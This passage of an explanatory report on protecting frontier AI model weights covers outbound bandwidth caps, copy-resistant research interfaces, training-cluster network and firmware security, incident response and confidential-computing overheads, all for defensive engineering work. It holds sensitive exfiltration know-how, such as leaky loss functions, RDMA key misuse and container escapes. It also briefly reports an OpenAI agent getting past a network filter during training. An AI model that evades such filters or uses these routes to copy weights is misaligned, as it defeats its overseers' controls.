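The limit also has to apply to the total traffic crossing the boundary. Even with a cap of 1 Mb/s on each machine, a thousand machines sending at once would release the 16-bit weights in under four and a half hours. Most network engineers would notice this, but the usual tools for capping individual users or connections make the mistake easy to make.

RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them extremely useful and thought developers could impose them without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and badly disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group as long as models stay large and the boundary has no gaps. RAND concedes that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

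### Outbound limits in practice

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's use of such limits. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is its set of safeguards for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The more than 100 new security controls included "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights. Most of the other controls followed practices established elsewhere, but Anthropic described this one as more specific to protecting weights.

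Anthropic did not publish the speed to which it limits outgoing data. It said it expected the limit to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, which implies that the May 2025 limit was not yet that low. The design also depends on security systems detecting and blocking unusual traffic, which the limit gives them time to do. Anthropic reported a side benefit familiar to network engineers, which is that staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems before they could impose the limit.

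Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has a gap where machine-learning work and security meet. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", a group that Anthropic defines to include anyone who can request temporary access to systems that process the weights. These people must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Those steps make misuse harder, but Anthropic did not claim that they would stop a determined researcher with a legitimate reason for access.

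The hardware cap in the SL5 draft, by contrast, does not depend on detection. It applies to "weight enclaves", the isolated networks used for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research on the most sensitive models. Other research happens in a larger protected network around them. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the cap's speed, since it depends on the model's size and on how long a theft must be made to take.

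Text usually fits under such a cap. At about four bytes per token, a 1 Mb/s boundary carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for about 600 people each reading a fast 50 tokens a second. That would suit many internal research groups but would be far too little for a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the outgoing traffic, such as discarding the text a model generates while reasoning, summarising results before they leave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a less capable model outside carry it out.

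Training across several sites is hard to reconcile with a bandwidth limit meant to slow the theft of weights. In the ordinary method, each site computes an adjustment to every parameter, and the sites average these adjustments at every step. The adjustments are about as large as the model, so each exchange involves 2 TB for a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter. One exchange would take half a year at 1 Mb/s. A 400-gigabit link would cut that to 40 seconds, but a thief could use the same link to copy the weights just as quickly. Exchanging less often helps the training more than the security, because even one exchange a day needs an average of 185 Mb/s, which is enough to copy the whole model in a day.

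The draft therefore requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that distributed training could still be possible if sites trained separately by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and exchanged their adjustments once a day on physical disks. An engineer who imposed the rule without understanding the training method might shut down a company's main project and not understand why the researchers objected.

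### Using weights without being able to copy them

Limits at the boundary are easier to tolerate if fewer people need direct access. RAND describes three kinds of copy-resistant interface that would meet its SL3 requirement.

Under the first arrangement, researchers can call only functions that the security team has checked. For a model in production, the function takes text and returns tokens, possibly with the scores the model gave to alternative tokens. Fine-tuning needs two more functions. One takes text converted to numbers, runs it through the model and returns the final layer's results. The other works backwards, taking the corrections wanted at the final layer and returning the corrections these imply for the input. A researcher can build a training method from these two functions without opening the weights file.

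Checking such functions takes some knowledge of machine learning, because some that look harmless can leak all of a model's weights. A function that returns one weight at a time is clearly dangerous if someone can call it a trillion times. RAND also warns against letting users supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors, and see the resulting score. An engineer could write the formula so that the scores reveal the weights piece by piece.

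The second kind of interface lets approved people run any code on a secured server but restricts what comes back. In RAND's example, code and data enter through one channel, and results leave through another at no more than 400 KB an hour. RAND also suggests giving each researcher a monthly allowance of 1 GB and capping the number of accounts, for example at 50. One dishonest researcher would need about 42 years to remove a 4-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model. Fifty working together, or one intruder with control of all fifty accounts, would need ten months. The allowances therefore also need a shared ceiling. RAND gives the example of less than 1% of the weights a year in total, which would be used up in under two weeks if all fifty researchers used their full allowances.

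For work that fits neither of these, RAND proposes an isolated room. Engineers there can read the weights freely, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This setup is expensive and hard to scale, and the device ban may get harder to enforce as people carry more electronics.

Interpretability research shows why no single interface suits everyone. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 numbers for every token it reads. At 16 bits per number, a full record of its internal activity on one token is 3.2 megabytes. An allowance of 400 KB an hour would let through about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, but the activity record for one token would take eight hours. Researchers have to do the analysis inside and bring out only the conclusion, which is awkward for exploratory work because they often don't know beforehand what they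 are looking for. RAND says much popular software for debugging and interpretability gives its users full access to the weights and, as people use it now, satisfies none of the three designs. Moving the work into an isolated room could solve that, but it would be considerably less convenient.

RAND suggests letting at most 100 people have output-restricted access, 50 have direct access in the isolated room, and 20 copy the weights. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of authorised people, perhaps to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Good interfaces ease the dispute somewhat, because they let people use the model without being able to copy its weights.

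### Habits that surprise newcomers

Programmers at a bank usually have to get new code reviewed before it touches anything valuable. Machine-learning researchers often write a few lines, run them on a shared machine with a model loaded, check the result and change the code again. Most of these experiments fail and nobody reuses the code, so reviewing each one could take longer than running it. Researchers also like to keep a copy of a checkpoint in their own directory, and they depend on a lot of outside code, some of which can run instructions hidden in a downloaded model file.

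Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding and unsigned code only in the enclaves, though a newcomer may want to forbid them everywhere. In the network outside, people and AI models may run code that has not had a full human review, provided it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. The rule depends on what the code can reach, so researchers can still experiment quickly on work that doesn't need the most sensitive weights.

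In 2025, Anthropic tightened its review of changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure. It used Claude to help review routine changes so that engineers would not slow down much. This is risky if the model is unreliable or an attacker has learned to fool it. The company said it relied on Claude's help mainly for less sensitive files.

### What each profession knows about the other

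Interview studies from 2020 to 2023 found industry poorly prepared to defend machine-learning systems. In *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. In *Industrial Practitioners' Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and found that they often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security threats. In *"Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy"* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, who had little training in the subject, struggled to judge the risk and worked in organisations that gave them few reasons to care.

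These studies had small samples and are now mainly of historical interest. They covered ordinary companies, and their questions were mostly about tricking or corrupting models. They provide little evidence of how well a security engineer at a frontier developer understands checkpoints, or how long it takes to learn about them.

A 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours says that most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and that some propose ideas without realising that security specialists already have a version of them. It also says that people who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern machine learning are rare and in high demand. This is a career adviser's impression, not based on a sample, but it is consistent with RAND's finding that even well-chosen experts could not agree on whether outbound limits work.

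### What to learn first

80,000 Hours calls a basic understanding of how AI systems are designed, trained and supplied helpful but "emphatically not required" for getting a job. That seems right for getting hired, but too low a standard for someone about to set a limit on outgoing data. They should be able to calculate a model's size from its parameter count and precision on their first day, and should know that a 4-bit copy may be good enough for a thief. They should also know that the weights are readable in memory whenever the model runs, and that querying a model gives very different access from holding its files. An experienced engineer can learn all this in a few hours.

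An afternoon of practice with a small open-weight model would help a security specialist understand how lowering the precision changes a model. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 GB at 4 bits. Anyone with a suitable computer can convert it from 16 bits to 4, compare the two versions' answers, and see that the files' hashes differ.

The next things to learn are specific to the employer and best learned at work. They include where the training software writes checkpoints, who may delete them, how the model is split, which teams make variants, and what a normal restart looks like in the logs. A day with a researcher will probably teach more of this than a general course. Before approving an interface for fine-tuning or interpretability, the engineer also needs a working understanding of how training passes corrections backwards through a model,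 or a colleague who has one and will try to break the design.

The mathematics behind training methods and the design of new model architectures can wait, and many security engineers will never need either.

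## Cloud and infrastructure security experience in accelerator clusters

Most of what cloud security engineers know about protecting shared machines applies directly in a training cluster. The main exception is the network between the accelerators. Data crosses it too fast for security equipment to read, and it bypasses the operating system, where much security software runs.

### The layers of a cluster

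*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 accelerators in five buildings. Short, very fast links join each group of 72 accelerators so that they work almost as one machine. Beyond each group, a back-end network gives each accelerator 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) for exchanging data with other accelerators, and a front-end network gives each one 200 Gb/s for ordinary traffic. The site also has storage systems and conventional servers that prepare data.

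A researcher starts a training run by submitting a job to a scheduler, the software that assigns machines to jobs. Two common schedulers are Slurm, which comes from scientific computing, and Kubernetes, which comes from the cloud. The job runs in containers, packages that hold a program and the code it depends on. A container keeps its program separate from others on the same machine but shares the machine's operating system. The containers load data and the latest checkpoint from storage. The accelerators then compute and exchange results over the back-end network, and the job saves new checkpoints. The management plane starts, configures, updates and monitors the machines.

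| Layer | Works as it does in the cloud | Needs adapting | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Keeping an inventory, patching drivers | Clearing memory between jobs | Relying on monitoring software that sees only the main processor |
| Back-end network | Controlling changes to switches and cables | Separating whole jobs or zones | Inspecting all traffic, separate firewall rules for every pair of machines |
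| Storage | Access roles, encryption, access logs | Alerts on bulk reads, which restarts also cause | Detecting theft by volume alone |
| Job scheduler | Single sign-on, quotas, least privilege | Treating the right to submit a job as the right to run code near the weights | Reviewing every experiment by hand |
| Containers | Scanning and signing images | Checking the privileged software that connects containers to accelerators | Using containers as the only barrier between users who distrust each other |
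| Management plane | A separate network, strong login, recorded sessions | Checking firmware from many suppliers | Trusting the operating system's logs after an attacker controls the hardware beneath it |

The scheduler is a good place for a cloud engineer to start. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which covers a 504-accelerator cluster, describes a scheduler that divides machines into resource groups and handles each independently, partly to contain failures. A security team could use similar groups to keep jobs that handle sensitive weights off the machines that run untrusted code. This only works if network and storage permissions follow the same boundaries, because otherwise a job in a group that runs untrusted code can still open the checkpoint directory.

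### Why traffic inspection stops working

Cloud defence concentrates on data entering or leaving a system, which network engineers call north-south traffic. A firewall or inspection device at the boundary checks this traffic and blocks anything suspicious. Most training traffic is east-west, meaning it travels between machines inside the cluster.

Much of this traffic also travels by remote direct memory access (RDMA). In ordinary networking, the sender's operating system copies data out of a program and breaks it into packets, and the receiver's operating system reassembles them. *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains that this copying can become a bottleneck at hundreds of gigabits per second. With RDMA, a program registers an area of memory with its network card and receives a key for it. A remote machine with the key and the memory address can then read or write that memory directly, without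 involving the processor. Compatible cards can reach an accelerator's memory in the same way.

*RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) points out that the shortcut also bypasses the operating system's access controls. The data never passes through a firewall program or monitoring agent on the server. According to *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025), someone with a leaked key could copy data at high speed without detection, and a badly configured memory area could let one customer read another's data. RDMA developed in scientific clusters whose users trusted each other, so its designers had less reason to worry about these risks.

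Moving the inspection into separate hardware does not help much at this scale. Heer and colleagues built a programmable network card that can encrypt RDMA traffic and inspect packets with a small machine-learning model at 100 Gb/s. Covering the full back-end capacity of Meta's 83,000 accelerators would take eight of these cards per accelerator, or 664,000 in total. Faster cards would reduce the number, but the developer would still be paying to inspect huge arrays of numbers in which an attack might have no recognisable pattern.

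Fine segmentation restricts intruders less in a training cluster than in a conventional cloud environment. In the cloud, an engineer can allow a web server to connect only to one database. The accelerators in a training job have to exchange data with many others, so rules that allow the job to run also let an intruder move between many machines. At 800 Gb/s, the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model could cross a single accelerator's connection in 20 seconds.

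### What replaces inspection

The simplest replacement is a firm boundary around the whole cluster, with inspection and outbound limits on the front-end network. Cloud engineers know how to build this, but they also have to make sure that storage, management and back-end connections can't be used to bypass it.

Inside that boundary, security teams could divide the cluster according to its network layout. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that spans several buildings. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so the engineers keep each replica, a group of thousands of accelerators that trains a full copy of the model, inside one zone or building. Only exchanges between replicas travel from one zone or building to another, so a security boundary there would interrupt far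 less traffic than one around every server.

Virtual networks can enforce such divisions without reading the data. Switches attach a label to each packet and deliver it only to machines in the matching group. Cloud companies use this technique to separate customers, and *ScaleAcross* (2026) studies it for training across several sites. The technique would not stop an attacker who has taken over a machine in the target's group.

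The security team can also set permissions before a job starts. The scheduler assigns machines to the job, so it can limit which ones receive memory keys and make those keys expire when the job ends. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* proposes short-lived keys with narrow permissions, enforced by a data processing unit, which is a network card with its own processor. An intruder who controls the server's main operating system would then find it harder to change the rules. The protection depends on the card and its firmware, which the team also has to secure.

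RDMA lacks built-in encryption, according to *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026), but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that encryption is common in modern network cards, which run at up to 800 Gb/s. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025) explains that the newer Ultra Ethernet design includes encryption and address authentication in its transport layer. Encryption protects against someone tapping a cable or switch but not against someone who controls a machine at either end, and it makes traffic even harder to inspect in transit.

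The most promising data for detecting intruders may come from the engineers who keep training runs going. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that collects communication records from every accelerator every 5 to 20 seconds. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, it identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. A security team could use similar records to learn which machines normally talk to each other and when. But the tool finds machines that delay the job, so it might miss an intruder who copied data without slowing anything down.

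### The management plane

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that administrators use to switch the server on, change how it boots and install firmware. The BMC works even when the main operating system is off. Meta's site has 83,000 accelerators, two per server, so there are more than 40,000 servers to manage.

An attacker who controls these systems can change what a machine runs before its operating system loads, without having to defeat the training software. The change may survive a complete reinstallation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, counts such tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centers. It cites research that found BMC flaws ranging from leaked passwords to full remote access.

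Cloud engineers have the right habits for this layer. They keep management networks separate, require multi-factor authentication, restrict administrators to hardened machines and record their sessions. The range of equipment takes more learning. Accelerators, network cards, switches and storage controllers each have firmware, and a team that checks only the servers will miss most of it. An engineer from a large cloud company may have relied on specialists for all of these without realizing it, and should find out which protections they provided.

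Automation needs as much scrutiny as human administrators. Software in Meta's clusters detects and removes faulty servers automatically. An attacker who stole the credentials of software that can reboot or reconfigure thousands of machines could do great damage, so such software should have a limit on how many machines it can change at once. The limit has to be high enough for the software to handle real failures, which are frequent at this scale.

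### Containers and shared accelerators

Experienced cloud engineers don't treat a container as a strong barrier, because a flaw in the shared operating system can let a program escape. Accelerators add another escape route, because a container needs the host machine's drivers to use them, and privileged software has to make parts of the host available inside the container.

Nvidia's Container Toolkit does this job. In September 2024, Nvidia patched a serious flaw in it, CVE-2024-0132, that researchers at the security firm Wiz had found. The flaw affected version 1.16.1 and earlier in their default configuration. A malicious container image could gain access to the host's files because the toolkit checked something that could change before the toolkit used it. Nvidia released the patch in version 1.16.2, but an attacker could bypass it. In February 2025, Nvidia disclosed the bypass as CVE-2025-23359,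 which affected versions up to 1.17.3, and fixed it in version 1.17.4.

An engineer could have limited the damage without knowing anything about neural networks. The usual approach is to assume that a container will eventually fail, check what else is on the host, and put users who distrust each other on separate virtual or physical machines. At an AI developer, the host may hold credentials for checkpoint storage or another team's model, so outside code should not run there, even in a container.

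Some leaks are particular to accelerators. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if a system fails to clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next user may be able to read what is left. They also cite research in which repeated memory accesses disturbed neighbouring data on a graphics processor and badly reduced a model's accuracy. Dividing one accelerator among several users makes such problems more serious. A developer can avoid much of the risk to its most valuable models by giving each job whole machines and clearing them afterwards, though this leaves some capacity unused.

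Even a cluster with a single owner has tenants, in effect, because research teams, contractors and AI agents may all run code there and shouldn't automatically have access to each other's work. If a cloud company owns the machines, there is also a conflict over trust. Guo and Tomlinson describe users who want privacy, model owners who want to protect their weights, and operators who need to protect the site from both. Hardware that encrypts data in use may ease this conflict, but it has problems of its own.

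### Where existing standards fall short

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares widely used security standards with the way training clusters work. Four are from NIST: the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, SP 800-53, SP 800-171 and the AI Risk Management Framework. The others are ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, an audit scheme common among cloud providers; and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

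The Foundation assumed a data center with one owner and one tenant that exists to train frontier models, and tried not to depend on any supplier's hardware. This keeps the problem manageable, but a developer that rents capacity or serves customers from the same site will face further difficulties. The Foundation found that the standards were not designed for AI training, though many of their controls remain essential. It identified six gaps:

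1. Standards assume that defenders can inspect traffic at boundaries, while most training traffic stays on a fast internal network.
2. The management plane can spread a single compromise across the whole cluster.
3. Accelerators, network cards, switches and their firmware all have to be trustworthy, and buyers have little leverage over the few companies that supply them.
4. Checkpoints are both a recovery mechanism and a portable copy of the model, but standards say too little about protecting them.
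5. Ordinary monitoring may be unable to keep up with the data, and lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery.
6. State attackers may exploit physical access, power and cooling systems, or signals that leak from equipment. Standards for ordinary data centers rarely cover those signals well.

The Foundation recommends starting with NIST's SP 800-53B controls for high-impact systems and recording where accelerator and management networks need substitute controls. Developers should define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets and treat checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. They should give the management plane "Tier-0" status, which enterprise security teams reserve for systems that control all the others. This involves isolating its networks, securing access to baseboard management controllers (BMCs), monitoring where possible, vetting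 firmware suppliers and setting rules for updates. Developers also need a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and response plans for weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and tampering with training data. These plans should allow for attackers who stay hidden and for long recoveries. In the longer term, the Foundation wants standards bodies to extend existing control catalogues through overlays and profiles.

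This is sound advice for everything except the first gap. Engineers who understand both networking and training still have to design a substitute for inspection on the internal network, because recording the need for one does not provide it.

Guo and Tomlinson's NIST draft, SP 800-239, covers more kinds of data center. NIST released it on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It builds on NIST's earlier security work for scientific supercomputers, which have similar hardware, and divides a data center into four zones for computing, storage, access and management. Scientific centers also have an access zone, but the one at an AI data center is more exposed because it handles customers' requests and exchanges data with outside systems. The draft covers only the computing environment. NIST is leaving the building, power and cooling, staff and supply chain to a related project, although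 the draft discusses insiders and suppliers as threats.

Several of the draft's 14 groups of threats and challenges are missing from the Foundation's list, such as chips that silently produce wrong results and customers who attack each other through shared hardware. Guo and Tomlinson recommend stronger protection for the access zone, extensive logging, hardware that verifies software before it runs, human approval for critical actions, and fault-tolerant workflows. They also say operators should build security and verification into the design from the start.

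The draft also recommends zero trust, in which systems continually check every user, device and request. Cloud engineers will know this approach well, but it conflicts with RDMA, which gains its speed by skipping checks on individual reads and writes. The draft praises RDMA's performance but does not explain how to reconcile it with zero trust. A realistic version would authenticate machines and jobs when they connect, then rely on short-lived keys until the jobs finish.

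The draft is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects the final version could end up in federal contracts, as SP 800-53 did. It also notes that the draft puts more of the burden on data center operators than on model owners or users.

### Training clusters and inference clusters

An inference cluster looks more like an ordinary cloud service. An AI gateway checks customers' requests, sends them to a suitable server and limits how much each customer can use. Engineers who have protected other APIs will know about authentication, quotas and floods of traffic. They will have to adapt their filters, because a harmful prompt can be ordinary prose and a customer can copy the model using requests that each look legitimate.

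Having more copies of a model also increases the risk, because an attacker needs only one. A cluster the size of Meta's, used only to serve a trillion-parameter model, could hold up to about 7,500 copies at eleven accelerators each. The real number would be lower because customers' conversations also need memory. Training clusters hold fewer copies, but they also contain the data, code and checkpoints that a saboteur would want to change.

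Storage traffic also differs between training, which reads data in large batches and saves checkpoints often, and inference, which mostly makes many small reads. A server that has finished loading its model rarely needs to read all the weights again, so a large read is a more useful warning sign in an inference cluster than in a training cluster.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could build highly secure sites now with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A public service that changes every few weeks could hardly work under those conditions.

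Training and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because reinforcement learning requires the cluster to run the model as well as train it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a four-week campaign on about 10,500 accelerators, with between 3.9 and 5.4 running the model for each one training it. The model's attempts ran in separate sandboxes (isolated environments for executing code) across more than 20 clusters and two cloud providers. An engineer who assumed that training happens on a closed network would have missed thousands of accelerators running the model and all the connections to the sandboxes. Those connections need particular care, given that an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training in September 2026.

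### Responding to an incident during a run

When a cloud server looks suspicious, security teams usually isolate it, copy its disk and memory for investigators, and start a clean replacement. Customers may never notice, but in ordinary synchronous training all the accelerators must work together, so removing one server stops the entire job.

If each accelerator costs $1 an hour, pausing a cluster of 100,000 costs $100,000 for an hour and $2.4 million for a full day. Security staff can expect a training team to ask what evidence justifies the loss.

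But training runs stop even without security pauses. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster this large has a failure every 18 minutes. With ordinary synchronous training, recovery takes about ten of those minutes, leaving 44% of the time for useful work. Their method restarts only the affected replica while the others continue, which raises the useful share to 80%. Even at that rate, the cluster loses 480,000 accelerator-hours on a normal day. A half-hour security pause would add about a tenth to that loss, plus the time to restart.

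The same method can contain an attack with less lost computing time. If a suspicious server belongs to a replica with 5,000 accelerators, taking that replica offline for a day loses 120,000 accelerator-hours instead of 2.4 million. Spare servers could bring it back sooner. Isolating one replica is reasonable if the compromise is limited to a few machines, but if the attacker controls the management plane, leaving the rest of the cluster running gives them more time.

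Sabotage spreads faster than the effects of a broken machine. Replicas combine their adjustments after every training step, which takes about 20 seconds, so a malicious change in one can soon affect them all. The developer then has to return to a checkpoint from before the attack. If the attack began three days earlier, that discards up to 7.2 million accelerator-hours of work, and the pause for investigation adds only a small part of the total loss. The developer therefore has a reason to keep some older checkpoints, even though each is another copy to protect.

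Sabotage is hard to distinguish from a hardware fault. On a run with about 32,000 accelerators, Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. Meta's engineers find bad hardware by repeating the same training on different servers and looking for checkpoints that don't match. This method could also help reveal tampering on particular machines, but it would miss poisoned data, because every server would produce the same bad result.

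Routine repairs can also destroy evidence. Rebooting a server clears its memory, and automation may reboot it before anyone suspects an attack. The security and operations teams should agree on which warning signs require setting a server aside intact. Investigators also need secure storage for their copies of the evidence, because a memory image may contain model weights.

### The first month and the first year

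A cloud security engineer can be useful within a month. They can map the front-end, back-end, storage and management networks, including any connection that bypasses the main boundary, and block researchers' machines from reaching management controllers. They can also check who may submit jobs, which jobs can read checkpoint storage, and whether the container software has current patches. None of this requires a new security product or a pause in training.

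It is also a good time to sit with the operations team during a few failures and see which systems can reboot machines automatically. A rehearsal with the training team can then settle any disagreements, before an attack, about who may stop a run, who may take one replica offline, and how much evidence each decision requires.

Other work is likely to take many months. Dividing the back-end network safely requires experience with RDMA and access to a test cluster, since a mistake on the live cluster could stop a run. Detection based on communication records requires a history of normal jobs and some simulated attacks. Checking firmware depends on suppliers who may be slow to share information, and replacing insecure equipment may have to wait for the next purchase.

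Few people have experience in both cloud security and machine-learning infrastructure. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving identifies shortages of mid-career security engineers from large cloud companies, AI developers and national security, and of people who have worked closely with machine-learning infrastructure. She calls her investigation relatively shallow, but the skills she names match the difficult parts of the job. A developer that can't find both in one person can pair a cloud security engineer with someone who runs the training network.

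## Hardware security and confidential computing

Confidential computing helps protect a model's weights while the model is running, which encrypted storage can't do. It keeps the decrypted weights inside hardware that even the machine's administrators can't inspect. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual basis for this, a trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is an isolated part of a computer that encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it.

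Confidential computing on current chips protects well against an intruder who has taken over a server's software, and it slows the chips little if engineers configure them properly. It is much weaker against someone who can open the server. On Nvidia's Blackwell generation, it also doesn't extend efficiently across a large training cluster.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server. It copies the encrypted weights there but keeps the decryption key. The server has to earn the key:

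1. **Root of trust.** The chip maker fuses a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or host system ever sees this key. A valid signature therefore shows that a genuine chip made it. The owner of the weights has to trust the maker not to have kept a copy of the key or built in a backdoor.
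2. **Measured start-up.** The chip rejects firmware that its maker has not signed, and the hardware records a hash of the software that loads. The record identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws, so the owner has to trust the people who wrote it.
3. **Attestation.** The processor and the accelerator sign their records, and a verification service compares them with a list of approved values. A match shows which devices and software started up. The owner relies on the signing keys staying secret and on whoever maintains the list. Nvidia runs one such service itself.
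4. **Key release.** The owner's key server sends the decryption key only after a match. This proves nothing new, but it enforces the owner's decision. The owner can run the key server on its own premises and trust only its own staff.
5. **Decryption inside the protected environment.** The server decrypts the weights and runs the model where its administrators can't read them. The owner has to trust the hardware's isolation and every program inside, since any of them might be able to read the weights.
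6. **Encrypted output.** The protected environment encrypts the model's answers before they leave, and a tag on each message reveals tampering. Neither shows that the contents are harmless. A compromised program inside could send out the weights in encrypted form, so a developer still needs outbound limits.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes confidential computing as separating the roles of model owner, data owner and compute provider. A developer that runs its own data center may fill all three roles, but it still gains useful protection from an intruder or employee with administrator rights.

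### Adding accelerators

Confidential computing came to processors first. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each run a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system can't read. Large models also need accelerators, so their weights must stay unreadable while moving from the processor to those chips.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how Nvidia's accelerators receive data from a protected virtual machine. The accelerator can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the driver places encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The accelerator copies the data in, checks it and decrypts it. Anyone who controls the host can look at the buffer but sees only encrypted data. A counter changes the encryption for every message, so identical data looks different each time and an attacker can't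 replay an old message.

A newer standard called TDISP would let the accelerator use the protected memory directly over an encrypted link. The processor, the accelerator and the software all have to support it.

The links between accelerators also need protection. Nvidia's Hopper generation leaves these links unencrypted in its eight-accelerator mode. Nvidia says it removed the encryption to improve performance. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links for up to eight accelerators in one confidential virtual machine.

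Published descriptions differ on whether data in the accelerator's own memory is encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes it as encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the accelerator decrypting data once it reaches protected memory, and Thiergart and colleagues list accelerator memory among the places where data is unencrypted during computation. A buyer should ask the vendor which description applies, because the answer determines what someone could learn by probing the chip package.

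Confidential mode also disables a debugging port on the accelerator and restricts the server's management controller to basic health data. It turns off performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing. Machine-learning engineers use these counters to diagnose slow code, so a security team should expect complaints. Nvidia provides a development mode that turns the counters back on, and the key server should not release production weights to a machine in that mode.

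Some accelerators lack native support for confidential computing. An Anthropic white paper on confidential inference distinguishes designs that use accelerators with native support from those that connect a protected processor to an accelerator without it.

### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid measured the speed of the same server with confidential mode on and off, but did not test whether the protection works. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but they published bad results along with good ones. Nvidia has published its own measurements. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested an older H100 accelerator that had to keep swapping models in and out of memory.

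| Measured by | Hardware | Model and workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Same model and workload | About 3% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Same model, 256-token answers | 14% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B on unmodified serving software | 34–39% less |
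| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Training a 41-billion-parameter model at 16 bits | 13% more time per step |
| Nvidia | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | Several language models, swapped in and out | 31–41% less |

The average performance loss across the 14 settings in Nvidia's table is 3.9%, so 96% of normal performance would be a fairer summary than Nvidia's headline figure of 98%.

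The largest performance losses in confidential mode come mostly from software. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor gives the accelerator a piece of work. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, this happened about 185 times per step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Recording the sequence of work once and replaying it as a unit removes most of the delay. Unmodified software also makes the accelerator wait while each new token travels back to the processor. After Asad and Grunseid fixed both problems, a single accelerator usually lost about 1% or less.

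Encrypting the links between accelerators cuts their bandwidth by 11 to 18%, and software can't remove this overhead. The slowdown per token is greatest for short answers because reading the prompt requires heavy traffic between accelerators, and a long answer spreads that delay over more tokens.

Loading a model is also much slower in confidential mode. In one test, the link from processor to accelerator carried 3.5 GB a second with confidential mode on and 51.6 GB with it off, so loading 180 GB of weights onto an accelerator would take 51 seconds instead of 3.5. The delay hardly matters for a server that loads one model and keeps it for days, but it explains the poor results when models keep changing.

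All these tests ran on single servers, so they don't measure how much confidential mode would slow frontier training. On the B200 system, confidential mode blocks accelerators from exchanging data directly with network cards. Traffic between servers has to go through the processors instead, over an encrypted path that carried about 10 GB a second per accelerator. The back-end network in Meta's 83,000-accelerator cluster is ten times as fast. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, but a tenth of the bandwidth could slow it far more than 13%.

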